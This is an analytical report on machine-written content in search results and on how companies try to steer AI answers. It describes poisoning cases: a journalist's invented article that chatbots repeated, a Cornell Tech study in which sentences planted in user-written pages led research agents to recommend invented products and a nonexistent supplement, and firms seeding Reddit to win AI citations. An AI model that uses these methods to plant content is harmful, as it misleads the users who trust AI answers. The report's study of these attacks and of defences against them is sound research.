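AI-written articles make up a much smaller share of top search results than of new articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14 percent of the articles in those results and 7 percent of those ranked first. The AI share was higher below the tenth position. When an AI-written and a human-written article both appeared for the same search, the human-written one tended to rank higher.

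Even these small shares may be too large. A raw count can be corrected with the formula

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

Graphite found that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles and missed 0.6 percent of AI articles. Correcting for these errors would reduce 14 percent to about 10 and 7 percent to about 3. But according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Graphite measured the misses only on articles from GPT-4o, so the detector may miss more text from other models. Researchers also told Axios that today's tools can't produce a definitive count.

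Comparing the 50 percent figure for new articles with the 14 percent figure for search results is misleading, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT. A better comparison is with all the pages that existed at the time. Projecting the growth rates from Visokay and colleagues backwards gives an estimate that about 20 percent of English pages contained AI text in June 2025, so Google's results had modestly less AI text than the web as a whole.

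Bing seems to have been less selective. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 searches on it, using article titles from the how-to site wikiHow. They could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that appeared, because the others lacked enough suitable pages. Of the classified sites, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written, and 44 percent of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten. These sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the rest.

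| Count | Where the text was | When | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | Sites new to the archive sample | First half of 2025 | 25% |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's top 20 for how-to searches | February to August 2025 | 13.6% |
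| Graphite | Articles on Google's first two pages | June 2025 | 14% |
| Graphite | Articles in first place on Google | June 2025 | 7% |

In laboratory tests by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, AI-written pages took more than their share of the top ten places. But the rankers in those tests scored only the text, whereas Google also uses links, and AI text is concentrated on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found that the least-linked 99 percent of sites accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since late 2021. The 900 or so most-linked sites, where AI text is rarest, hold about 30 percent of the web's total PageRank score. AI-written pages may therefore rank below their competitors for lack of links, even when the text is as good.

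Some publishers take over old web addresses, and may inherit the links that earlier owners earned. Two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had existed before 2023, and about a third of those had apparently been unused or abandoned. The former address of the Center for Governmental Studies, an American nonprofit, now hosts generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

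These figures are the best evidence that machine-written spam is common but rarely seen, and they weaken the case that cheap text alone can take over search results. But they come from searches on how-to questions and popular subjects, where well-linked pages already exist. None of these studies sampled searches for the names of small firms, where a page with few links may have no strong competitor. Even with an average of 14 percent, there could therefore be company names for which the company itself produced nearly every result.

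### Corporate press releases

Press releases come closer to reputation management than how-to articles do, because companies write them about themselves and pay services to distribute them. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 537,413 press releases from three services, dated from January 2022 onwards. They used statistics to estimate the AI share of text in whole batches, not in individual releases.

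The method attributed 2 to 3 percent of text from before ChatGPT to AI, which is its false alarm rate. By December 2023 the estimate was 16.4 percent on PRNewswire and 24.3 percent on Newswire, and both had barely changed by September 2024. On PRWeb, whose data ended in January 2024, it levelled off at around 15 percent. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on known mixtures of human and AI text, its estimates were always 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points too high, so the true shares at the two larger services were probably nearer 13 and 21 percent. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound.

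The most likely explanation for this rise is that AI saves office workers time, not that manipulation increased. The AI share of United Nations press releases reached 13.7 percent over the same period, and the UN's country offices have no rival products to push down in search results. PRWeb emphasizes SEO more than the other two services, but its AI share was no higher than that of PRNewswire, which serves larger corporations. The estimates also describe only how people wrote the releases, while defensive flooding depends on how many they issued.

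### When optimisation helps readers

SEO can correct search engines' mistakes. Suppose an engine ranks a careful review below a careless one because the careful reviewer gave the page a vague title. If the reviewer fixes the title and the page rises, readers benefit. Berman and Katona (2013) modeled this possibility in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* and found that some SEO can improve both the ranking and visitors' satisfaction.

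*The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings* (2010) treats competition for search rankings as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidders win. Some sites have a head start, and chance also affects the outcome. On a page without advertisements, SEO improves the ranking if and only if visitors tend to be worth sufficiently more to better sites than to worse ones. For example, an excellent hotel that earns more from each guest than a poor one would outspend it and rank higher.

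In a search for a company's name, the page most useful to the reader is seldom the one whose owner gains most from promoting it. The company may gain thousands of dollars if a reader doesn't see a complaint, while the customer who posted it gains nothing if it is read. The most informative page then has the smallest budget. A libelled contractor is an exception, because his accurate page is valuable both to him and to the reader.

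When the results page also carries advertisements, Berman and Katona find that SEO improves the ranking whether or not better sites value visitors more. Ads give a site a second chance at a click, so a weak site has less need to compete for the free results. This reasoning applies to sellers who want visitors, but not to a client who wants to hide a newspaper article, because an advertisement above the article doesn't lower its ranking.

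### Reputation or advertising income

Few studies separate content made to protect a reputation from content made to earn advertising income, and none of the counts above does. He and Govindan come closest by asking what each site stood to gain. In their Common Crawl sample, 80 percent of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 percent of other sites. Many belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, that used AI to write about their own services. A plumber's page on blocked drains may be useful, or it may exist to push a rival's page down the search results, and the text looks the same in both cases.

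Other sites plainly existed to earn advertising money, not to defend a reputation. One group of 18, all paid through the same Google advertising account, held more than 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs, each under the name of an invented author. Another group of 32 identical sites carried no advertisements. They linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links that raise their search rankings. Like Eliminalia's fake newspapers, these sites were used to improve someone else's ranking, but He and Govindan don't identify the customers or what they wanted.

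An AI detector is also the wrong instrument for this question, because it can't identify who wrote or paid for a page. It would miss the profiles that Terakeet's staff wrote for an ambassador, but flag a bakery's page if the owner had used a chatbot to edit the opening hours. A better method would be to draw a random sample of companies, record the first ten results for each name every month, and note who wrote or paid for each page. Some of the companies would later face a lawsuit or a damaging news story. If independent pages then disappeared from their results faster than from those of similar companies, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. The main difficulty would be finding out who paid, since the most expensive campaigns place their pages on respectable sites under other people's names.

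## What the sources behind AI answers show

The model behind an AI answer reads a limited set of pages and names a few products, and most people don't open the pages themselves. A 2025 Pew Research Center study found that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link in it on only 1 percent of visits. A company that wants to influence the answer therefore needs a sentence in one of the pages the model reads, even if the company doesn't own that page and hardly anyone visits it.

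Many of those pages are discussions on Reddit, where volunteers moderate most of the forums. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, a Bloomberg story from July 2026, reports that OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's owner, have deals to draw on these forums, and that chatbots cite Reddit more than almost any other site. Marketers want to be there because Reddit's members seem to have nothing to sell. Frankel and Kartik's theory predicts that the wider audience chatbots bring will make the forums less reliable for their own members.

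### One invented article

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, got a tip that a single blog post could change what AI systems tell people. He tested this by publishing an article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal website, which gets little traffic, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article ranked him first, citing the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place.

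Germain reported in February, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating his claim within a day of its publication, but Claude was not. The speed suggests that the systems found the page by searching the web, because companies train their models over months and a day-old page would not be in the training data.

The hot-dog topic made the test easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for it. It was a data void, and Germain's article was probably the only page that answered the question. A company would find it harder to take over the answer to "best accounting software", but searches for a new supplement or a small clinic are closer to the hot-dog case.

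The claim changed after Germain exposed it. On February 25, a reader of Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer about the contest from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Grok still named Germain, but as a "self-proclaimed" champion who had published a deliberately fake article to test AI systems. This was a single query. The answer probably changed because the BBC's story and the coverage of it had added pages about the hoax to a subject with few other sources. A supplement company that plants a false claim would not admit it a few days later, so its claim could last much longer.

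### The few pages that research agents rely on

AI companies also offer research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources. The many searches should make any single planted page less important. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription.

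Researchers found that AI research agents' searches kept returning the same pages. In three agents whose code is public, 17 to 23 percent of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group that compared products. Among commercial agents, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 percent of its citations from such sites, while OpenAI's took three out of 748, or 0.4 percent.

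Zhang and colleagues then measured how a planted recommendation affected the agents. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added a sentence praising an invented product or business to one user-written page. The researchers posted nothing online. The agents were not always affected, because they had to find the page and then use the sentence.

| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the planted sentence | Share of those runs in which the report named the invention | Share of all runs |
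|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The results varied by topic. When the agents received a planted sentence about an invented roadside assistance service, they named the service in 45 to 100 percent of their reports, compared with 0 to 30 percent for an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen page, perhaps because health authorities' websites supplied most of the results. These ranges are rough because each topic had only a handful of questions.

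A separate test used 460 questions adapted from posts on forums about supplements and similar substances, most of which American regulators have not approved. The agent received the planted sentence in 99 cases, and in 46, or 10 percent of all the questions, it recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Someone who reads such a report might buy and take something as a result.

Software that looks for unnatural wording could barely separate the planted text from ordinary posts. The planted text was more fluent than what real people write, so a filter that discards clumsy text would remove forum members' posts and keep the advertisements. Excluding user-written sites stopped the manipulation completely. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the reports worse, although the scores they measured fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They think the scale doesn't measure the value of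 first-hand accounts. They may be right, because a patient who wants to know how a treatment felt will not find that on a regulator's website.

These rates aren't a reliable estimate for today's chatbots. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose topics where people often rely on forums and where manipulation could be profitable. The simulation also assumed that the planted sentence stayed online, although a moderator might have deleted it before any search engine indexed it. The finding that agents return to the same few pages is more likely to last, since it depends on search rankings as well as the model.

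### A forum restricts its own subject

r/biohackers is a long-running subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. In 2026 many of its members wanted to discuss peptides, drugs made of short chains of amino acids that people usually inject or spray into the nose. Many are available only on a grey market. In late May the moderators announced that they would ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They accused sellers of covertly posting promotional material so that chatbots would pick it up. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes them as saying that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer engine optimisation.

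Love reports in *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* that the rule still let members discuss peptides and hormones in weekly threads that the moderators set up. This makes moderation easier, because a volunteer has to watch one long discussion instead of dozens of short ones.

The evidence against the sellers is the moderators' own account. *Moderadores de Reddit denuncian que empresas utilizan la plataforma* (Menghini, 2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, treats it as an allegation. The moderators also attributed the rule to a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts, some of which may have come from enthusiasts with nothing to sell. The moderators know their forum better than outsiders do, but they can see only accounts and posts, not who paid for them. Reddit replied that it uses people and software to detect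 manipulation and gives moderators tools to spot spam accounts, according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) and other reports.

Other forums have tightened their rules too. Zhang and colleagues say that after an early version of their study appeared, several online communities reported being targets of such content and changed how they moderate. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reports that Reddit's open source forum banned projects coded with AI in October. That ban responded to a glut of machine-made software, not to marketing, but it also shows volunteers banning a whole class of posts when they can't judge each one separately.

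Reddit announced on July 6 that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20 percent. The drop was from the same quarter a year earlier according to the Bloomberg story, but from the previous three months according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Engadget also reports that Reddit was revoking close to two million fake votes a day, which matters because votes decide which comments appear first.

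Members wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, so the 25,000 items amount to about 0.2 percent of what they post. But this site-wide average understates the problem in places where there is something to sell, because marketers gather there. Reddit attributes the rise in detected spam to better tools, not to more spam. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Reddit can't measure exposure to planted posts that its software missed.

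### Who pays for the cleaning

The Star reports that volunteer community moderators made more than 52 percent of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit between July and December 2025. In *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, ailewu, writing for Reddit's policy team, put the number of moderator removals at more than 81 million, 68.6 percent of them made by automated tools. That leaves about 25 million removals by hand, or nearly 140,000 a day. If each took ten seconds, which is a guess, the volunteers spent about 70,000 hours on them. At $25 an hour, their time would be worth roughly $1.8 million.

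Those removals cover every kind of rule-breaking, and nobody has measured what share were for marketing. The estimate also leaves out the time volunteers spend reading posts they decide to keep, writing rules, and answering members who object to them. When a planted post looks like an honest one, deciding whether to delete it takes much longer than deleting it.

The volunteers get no share of the revenue from the posts. Reddit reported revenue of $2.2 billion and net income of $530 million for 2025. It pays for its own filters, but it also sells access to the forums that the volunteers keep readable. The companies that run the chatbots benefit from the same unpaid work.

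Members of r/biohackers with a question about a peptide's side effects can no longer start a discussion about it there, and have to hope that a knowledgeable member reads the weekly thread. An honest seller who used to answer questions there under its own name has lost that opportunity too. In the market for Amazon reviews, honest sellers also lost more than shoppers did.

Buyers have fewer places left to check. In *The sloppification of peptides*, subtitled "Nobody in the comments is real", Stanley (2026) describes trying to buy peptides on the grey market. AI coding tools let anyone build a convincing shop, and the one he examined offered low prices, claims of laboratory tests and good reviews on Trustpilot. None of this told him whether the product was safe to inject. One buyer's experience in an unusually murky market is weak evidence about ordinary shopping, but forums are most useful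 in markets like this one, where regulators and established reviewers offer little guidance.

Removing posts burdens moderators more than marketers. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM plants content on Reddit for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day. When Reddit later took some of them down, she kept publishing at regular intervals so that newer posts would replace those that were removed. As in the contest model, removals only raise the number of posts a firm must publish for each one that stays up. AI makes each extra post almost free for the firm, but volunteer moderators may have to read every one.

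Ahmed also said that some customers in niche industries had gained citations by creating their own subreddits, which made them the moderators. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment in which OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking AI citations, built four subreddits and supplied the engagement itself. The subreddits reached 240 posts and 1,485 subscribers, and AI answers cited them 474 times. Reddit then deleted all four for content manipulation and did not restore them.

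This penalty is closer to what Hu's model recommends than removing single posts is. Ahmed's customers lose one post at a time and replace it, while OtterlyAI lost everything it had built. OtterlyAI still benefited somewhat, because its account of the experiment had been one of its most-read studies.

### Lists that put their publisher first

Companies also try to influence AI answers from their own websites. A common method is to publish a ranking of the best products in a field with their own product first, which marketers call a self-promotional listicle. It is usually clear who wrote the list, so it isn't astroturfing, but a reader of an AI answer may see only a product name and a small link.

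Lily Ray, a search consultant, has made the most detailed public measurements of these lists. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, she examined Google's AI Overviews for 100 searches of the form "best help desk software" on three dates between April and June 2026. Google cited companies' own lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69 percent) the answer did not recommend the company that wrote the list.

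By October the lists were doing worse. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports Ray's newer measurement, also of 100 business software searches. The brand was missing from the recommendations in 83 percent of the answers that cited its page, and citations of these lists had fallen by 38 percent.

Answers that cited a company's list often recommended its rivals. When asked for the best project management software, Google's AI cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion, which also appeared in those lists. Ray believes that Google changed its system to separate the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, and that recommendations now depend on how much the rest of the web discusses a brand. She acknowledges that nobody outside Google can be sure.

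A simpler mechanism could produce much the same pattern. Suppose four companies each publish a list that names the publisher and the same four market leaders. Across the four lists, each leader appears four times and each publisher once. A model that reads all four and favours the names they agree on would recommend the leaders over the publishers, without any change at Google. This doesn't easily explain why the omission rate rose from 69 to 83 percent, unless more companies had started publishing lists or Google had also changed something.

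Under either explanation, readers get a better answer than the publishers intended. A company has no reason to flatter its rivals, so the ones it names are worth knowing about. This may not last, because companies that notice their lists help the market leaders can name only weaker competitors instead, which would make the lists less useful to models. Counting mentions also favours firms that are already famous, whether or not their products are better.

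AI systems have also begun to warn readers about self-praise. When Ray asked Google for the best SEO experts, the AI Overview included a warning that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". She often got a similar warning from Claude. These warnings discount experts' claims for the reader, which lowers the standing of honest experts along with the others.

### Whether the lists pay

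Ray has a business interest in her findings. She founded one search consultancy, Algorythmic, and is a vice-president at another, Amsive. She works with companies whose sites Google has demoted, so warnings about risky tactics bring in business. But she published her searches and explained her method, so others can repeat the test. Her critics have business interests too. Grow and Convert, an agency that writes such lists for clients, disputed her earlier article, from February, saying its clients' data strongly suggested she was wrong.

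An obscure company recommended in 17 percent of the answers that cite its list may have had no recommendations before, so the 83 percent figure doesn't show that the lists fail. Measuring their effect would require knowing how often the same answers would have recommended the company without the list.

*Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Scrunch, another firm in the AI search business, of 10,000 pages that AI systems had cited. Answers mentioned a brand 39 percent of the time when they cited its own list, against 19 percent otherwise. They recommended the brand only 7 percent of the time when they cited its list, against 4 percent otherwise. Even this gain may not come from the list, because an AI system is more likely to cite a company's page when the question already suits the company.

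Makosiewicz (2026), in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires*, analyzed four months of data and found that self-promotion can get a page cited in an AI answer that recommends a competitor. This agrees with Ray, but the two results are not fully independent because both used the same database from the SEO software company Ahrefs.

A gain of three recommendations in every 100 answers can still be worthwhile for a company, because a list written by an AI system costs almost nothing to produce. Suppose 2,000 people a month read an answer that cites the company's list, and 60 more of them see the company recommended as a result. If 2 percent of those 60 buy and each sale earns $500, the list brings in $600 a month.

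The larger risk is losing ordinary search traffic. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which several software brands lost 29 to 49 percent of their visibility on Google within weeks in January 2026. A company that earns $100,000 a month through search and loses 29 percent of it would lose $29,000 a month, as much as the list in the example would earn in four years. A new company has no search traffic to lose, so the threat restrains established firms more than newcomers, who also have the most to gain from flooding in the contest model.

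A single list probably does not carry that risk. Many of the demoted sites Ray analysed, some of which belonged to her clients, had hundreds or even thousands of such articles, along with other bulk content. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that median traffic to companies' own lists had grown 38 percent by August, a figure unrelated to Ray's 38 percent. The data come from Indig, who examined 5.32 million search results and still found lists of the best products on 55 percent of first pages.

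The effect also differs between AI systems. In March Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covered 232,000 citations over 12 weeks. Self-promoting lists made up about 4 percent of ChatGPT's citations and 10 to 11 percent on the other platforms, and none showed a lasting correction. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* counted lists of every kind and found that citations of them fell by 30 percent in one month. According to Indig, Wikipedia and Reddit gained the lost share. If so, making company lists less useful also made these sites, which rely on volunteers, a more valuable target.

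The evidence so far suggests that a self-ranked list brings a small company a small gain at low cost, with an uncertain penalty. The gain should shrink as more companies adopt the tactic, as it did in controlled experiments with competing manipulators. Ray found 184 such pages from 146 brands among the sources of her AI Overviews, and the number of pages had grown sharply in 2025.

### Attackers, defenders and the rest

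The companies accused of spamming r/biohackers look like attackers, since they were seeking new customers in a community that other people had built. Nothing in the reports suggests that they were answering criticism there. OtterlyAI created its subreddits to see how many citations it could get, not to defend itself.

The finance company that Anthony Will described, which faced old complaints on Reddit, is a clearer example of a company defending its reputation. Its aim would be the same whether the complaints were outdated or still fair.

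Shopify, which sells software for online shops, is harder to classify. Ray says it once had more than 100 articles calling its own product the best for various uses, and that it now seems to be deleting many of them. Shopify leads its market, which suggests it published them to defend its position. But Ray also found that AI Overviews usually recommend market leaders anyway, because so many other sites do. Shopify may have gained as little from its lists as eBay did from advertising on its own name.

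Most of the 146 brands can't be sorted by motive, because their lists don't show why they published them. Ray estimated when each page went live from the month it first drew search traffic, and researchers could use those dates to check whether lists in a category tend to follow a rival's first one. That would be better evidence of an arms race than anything available now, although firms that heard the same advice at the same time would also publish in clusters.

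A company's motive makes no difference to a moderator who has to delete its post or a patient who believes it, but it does affect what would make the company stop. A company that posts to defend itself has a reason to stop when its rivals do, while one that posts to attack them would then find it easier to gain an advantage.

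## What platforms and the law can do

Moderators and regulators can seldom find out why a company published something, so most remedies ignore its motive and change what it stands to gain or lose. A company profits from one more page, post or review if

chance it stays visible × gain if it does > cost of producing it + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose an item costs a company $2 to write and place, has a 50 percent chance of staying visible, and earns $10 if it does. The average profit is $3, so the company publishes it. A platform could make such items unprofitable by charging more than $3 to post or by removing more than 80 percent of them. Readers could do the same by trusting them less, until a visible item earned less than $4. A regulator that caught one item in 10,000 would need a fine above $30,000.

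Each remedy puts part of the burden on someone other than the company, and companies adapt to all of them. Google has mainly tried to change how likely content is to stay visible.

### Google's rules on bulk publishing

Before 2024 Google's spam rules covered "automatically generated content". In *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, Rijo (2026) says that judging content by whether it was automated stopped working once language models wrote fluently and light editing could disguise their output. In late 2023 a marketer boasted of copying the topic list of Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on those topics for a startup called Causal. Causal's traffic fell by more than two-thirds between early October and mid-December that year, to about 190,000 visits.

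In March 2024 Google replaced the old rule with a ban on "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether people or machines write them. The definition comes close to describing defensive flooding, but like the old rule it has the weakness of depending on the publisher's purpose. Google has never published how many pages trigger the ban.

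Google enforces the rule through SpamBrain, its machine learning spam detector, and through human reviewers, whose decisions a site can appeal. Offending pages rank lower or disappear from search results. Rijo adds that a site that breaks the rule can also lose its income from Google's ads, and that since December 2024 Google has not let companies advertise pages that reviewers have removed from search.

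Other parts of Google's policy cover much of what Eliminalia did, such as spreading pages over many sites to hide their scale and planting links in forum comments. The policy also restricts third-party material that a respected site hosts mainly because the site ranks well, but it exempts press release services, opinion columns and sponsored articles meant for the host's own readers. A well-written profile that a university or charity publishes under its own editors' supervision would probably comply with the policy. The most expensive kind of reputation work is therefore probably also the least likely to be penalized.

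In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. Corbeels (2026), in *Google AI Spam Policy*, notes that AI-written text is still not automatically spam. Rijo reports that in October Google also told publishers it is "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand for accuracy. If a check takes 20 minutes at $25 an hour, it adds about $8 to a page that otherwise costs almost nothing. Companies that followed this advice would publish far less, but Google can't see whether anyone has checked a page.

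### How long spam updates last

Google also improves its spam detection in batches, which it calls spam updates. It released one in 2025 and four in 2026, on March 24, June 24, August 18 and September 24. The gap between the 2026 updates shrank from 92 days to 55 and then 37. The March update took about 19.5 hours to roll out, and the September one took 13 days and 16 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*). Google did not say which sites it had targeted.

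Outsiders disagree about how much the August update changed rankings. SE Ranking, which sells SEO software, tracked 100,000 American search terms and found that 16.7 percent of the pages in the top ten fell out of the top 100, compared with 9.2 percent over a similar period in July (Fernandez, 2026, *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*). The agency Safari Digital, which follows more than 100 websites, saw little change on first pages. Both can be right if the losses fell mostly on sites that an agency wouldn't have as clients. Nobody checked whether the pages that disappeared were spam.

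The evidence on how long mass-produced pages keep their search rankings is better. For Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, SE Ranking bought 20 new domains and published 100 unedited AI articles on each, all answering how-to questions. After a month, 28 percent of the pages that ranked at all were in the top 100. About three months after publication, 3 percent of pages were in the top 100. Over 16 months the 2,000 articles drew 1,381 clicks, an average of less than one per article.

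The August 2025 spam update unexpectedly helped some of these sites. Ten of the 20 had a two-week rise in the number of searchers who saw them, and the share of pages in the top 100 recovered to 20 percent. Six of the ten soon fell back. The update may have cleared away worse pages that had ranked above them, though SE Ranking did not test this.

Established companies keep their traffic gains for longer. Ray's *It Works Until It Doesn't* tracks more than 220 websites that sellers of AI writing tools, or the sites themselves, had identified as customers. Page counts typically grew for six to twelve months, traffic peaked three to six months after that, and most of the gain disappeared within another year. By May 2026, 54 percent of the sites had lost at least 30 percent of their peak traffic, and 22 percent had lost at least three-quarters.

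These figures probably exaggerate Google's part in the decline. Any site looks worse when compared with its own best month, and sellers choose customers for success stories when the customers' traffic is high. Ray herself lists redesigns, competitors and seasonal changes as other possible causes. Separating Google's effect from these would require a comparison with similar sites that had not published AI content in bulk.

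A company that floods search results can apparently expect to benefit for a year or more before any penalty. A software firm that wants customers for a decade may still lose more than it gains. An executive who needs clean search results only until a trial ends may not, and he can use a new site that has no other traffic to lose. Google says a site may recover after Google's systems have seen it comply over a period of months, so the penalty is heavier for a company that needs its site for other things.

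Companies may also have a reason to keep publishing. In March 2026 SE Ranking added new AI articles to eight of its sites, and the older articles began to appear more often in search results. One business site went from 458 appearances in February to 7,750 in March. If this effect lasts, which is still unclear, publishing new pages regularly would help keep older pages visible.

### Why enforcement at the source is hard

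A Google spam update works best when the offender owns the site. To influence an AI answer, a marketer can put one sentence in a Reddit thread, and Google can't demote Reddit without also demoting millions of honest posts. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on this problem. In the paper's experiments with research agents, excluding user-written sites stopped the manipulation, but readers would also have lost first-hand accounts. Google can ask Reddit to remove a post, but that passes the work to volunteer moderators, who, like Google, can't see who paid for it.

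Google also has to infer purpose from patterns, and some innocent sites share those patterns. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* describes four sites, one of which had more than 1.5 million pages, about 85 percent of them generated from templates. The rest included user contributions that looked genuine, but the whole site fell in Google's results. After the June update, anonymous site owners commenting on Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* reported losing up to 80 percent of their traffic and denied spamming. Others complained that lists in which companies rank themselves were still doing well. The commenters may include spammers, so their complaints can't establish an error rate, and Google doesn't publish one.

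### When good pages and manipulation look alike

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models the contest between companies and an AI search engine as a repeated game. In each round, a company sees how the engine currently treats suspicious pages and rewrites its own page to win more citations. The engine receives both versions of the page, estimates what the company was trying to do, and adjusts its defence. The company has an advantage because it knows the engine's rule, whereas the engine must infer the company's.

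The engine also has to worry about demoting good pages by mistake. Grouping the paper's terms, the strength of its best defence is

(B − H × ρ) / K, or zero if this is negative

B is the visibility that manipulated pages lose when the penalty is made slightly stronger, H is the harm from demoting good pages, and K measures how quickly stronger penalties stop being worthwhile. The correlation ρ measures how much signs of manipulation and signs of quality tend to occur on the same pages. If B is 0.4, H is 0.5 and K is 1, the best penalty strength is 0.4 when ρ is zero and 0.2 when ρ is 0.4. When ρ is 0.8 or higher, the engine does best not to penalise manipulation.

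Reputation management raises ρ because a careful firm writes clear, accurate, well-organised pages about its client. The better those pages are, the more an engine would lose by acting against them.

In simulations lasting five rounds, companies also learned to disguise optimised pages. When the engine only penalised suspicious pages, the rewriting software used neat formatting in the first round, but by the third it was imitating authentic sources and avoiding the look of optimised text. Unsupported claims accumulated over the rounds.

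Xu and colleagues propose that engines should also reward pages for facts the engine can check. If a company rewrites a page about earbuds to make the eight-hour battery life easier to find, the engine gives the page credit, provided the original page contained the figure. It gives no credit for phrases like "industry-leading". The credit lowers the page's suspicion score, and less suspicious pages come earlier in the material the engine reads.

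They compared rewarding facts with other defences on three sets of questions and three AI models, adding two scores together. The first is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence took back, and the second is the change in those pages' visibility compared with no rewriting. On shopping questions with one of Google's models, removing suspicious pages scored 50.2 and −50.8, for a total of −0.6, while rewarding facts scored 14.4 and 2.2, for a total of 16.6. Across all the tests, the total for rewarding facts was on average 12.1 points higher than that of the best alternative.

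The total makes the proposal look better than it is. By these definitions, it can rise far above zero only if rewriting had made the pages more visible before the defence acted. The figures imply that rewriting had raised visibility by about 19 percent when the engine rewarded facts, and not at all when it removed suspicious pages. Direct ratings of quality are easier to interpret. With rewards, the rewritten shopping pages were somewhat better, averaging 0.760 compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences, but the answers hardly improved, averaging 0.520 compared with 0.506 to 0.515.

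The method would also do little against a flood of pages, most of which would be new. It needs an earlier version of each page, so new pages receive no credit and face only the ordinary penalty. When the researchers let a company create its own page as evidence, a substantial share of its invented claims escaped detection. Rewarding checkable facts also can't discourage a company from publishing thirty accurate pages that all leave out the same complaint.

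### The American rule on fake reviews

Governments deter manipulation mainly through penalties. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Employees who review their company's products must disclose that they work there. Mondaq also lists provisions on review sites that a company secretly controls, the suppression of reviews, and misleading use of follower or view counts. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

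According to *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026), the rule's main effect is that the FTC can go straight to federal court and ask for such penalties. How much this deters a seller depends on the chance of being penalised. In the earlier example, a fake Amazon review costs the seller of the worse product about $19. If the FTC penalised one fake review in 10,000 at the maximum, the expected penalty would be $5.31 per review, which raises that cost by a little over a quarter. At one in 1,000, it would be $53, and the cost would almost quadruple.

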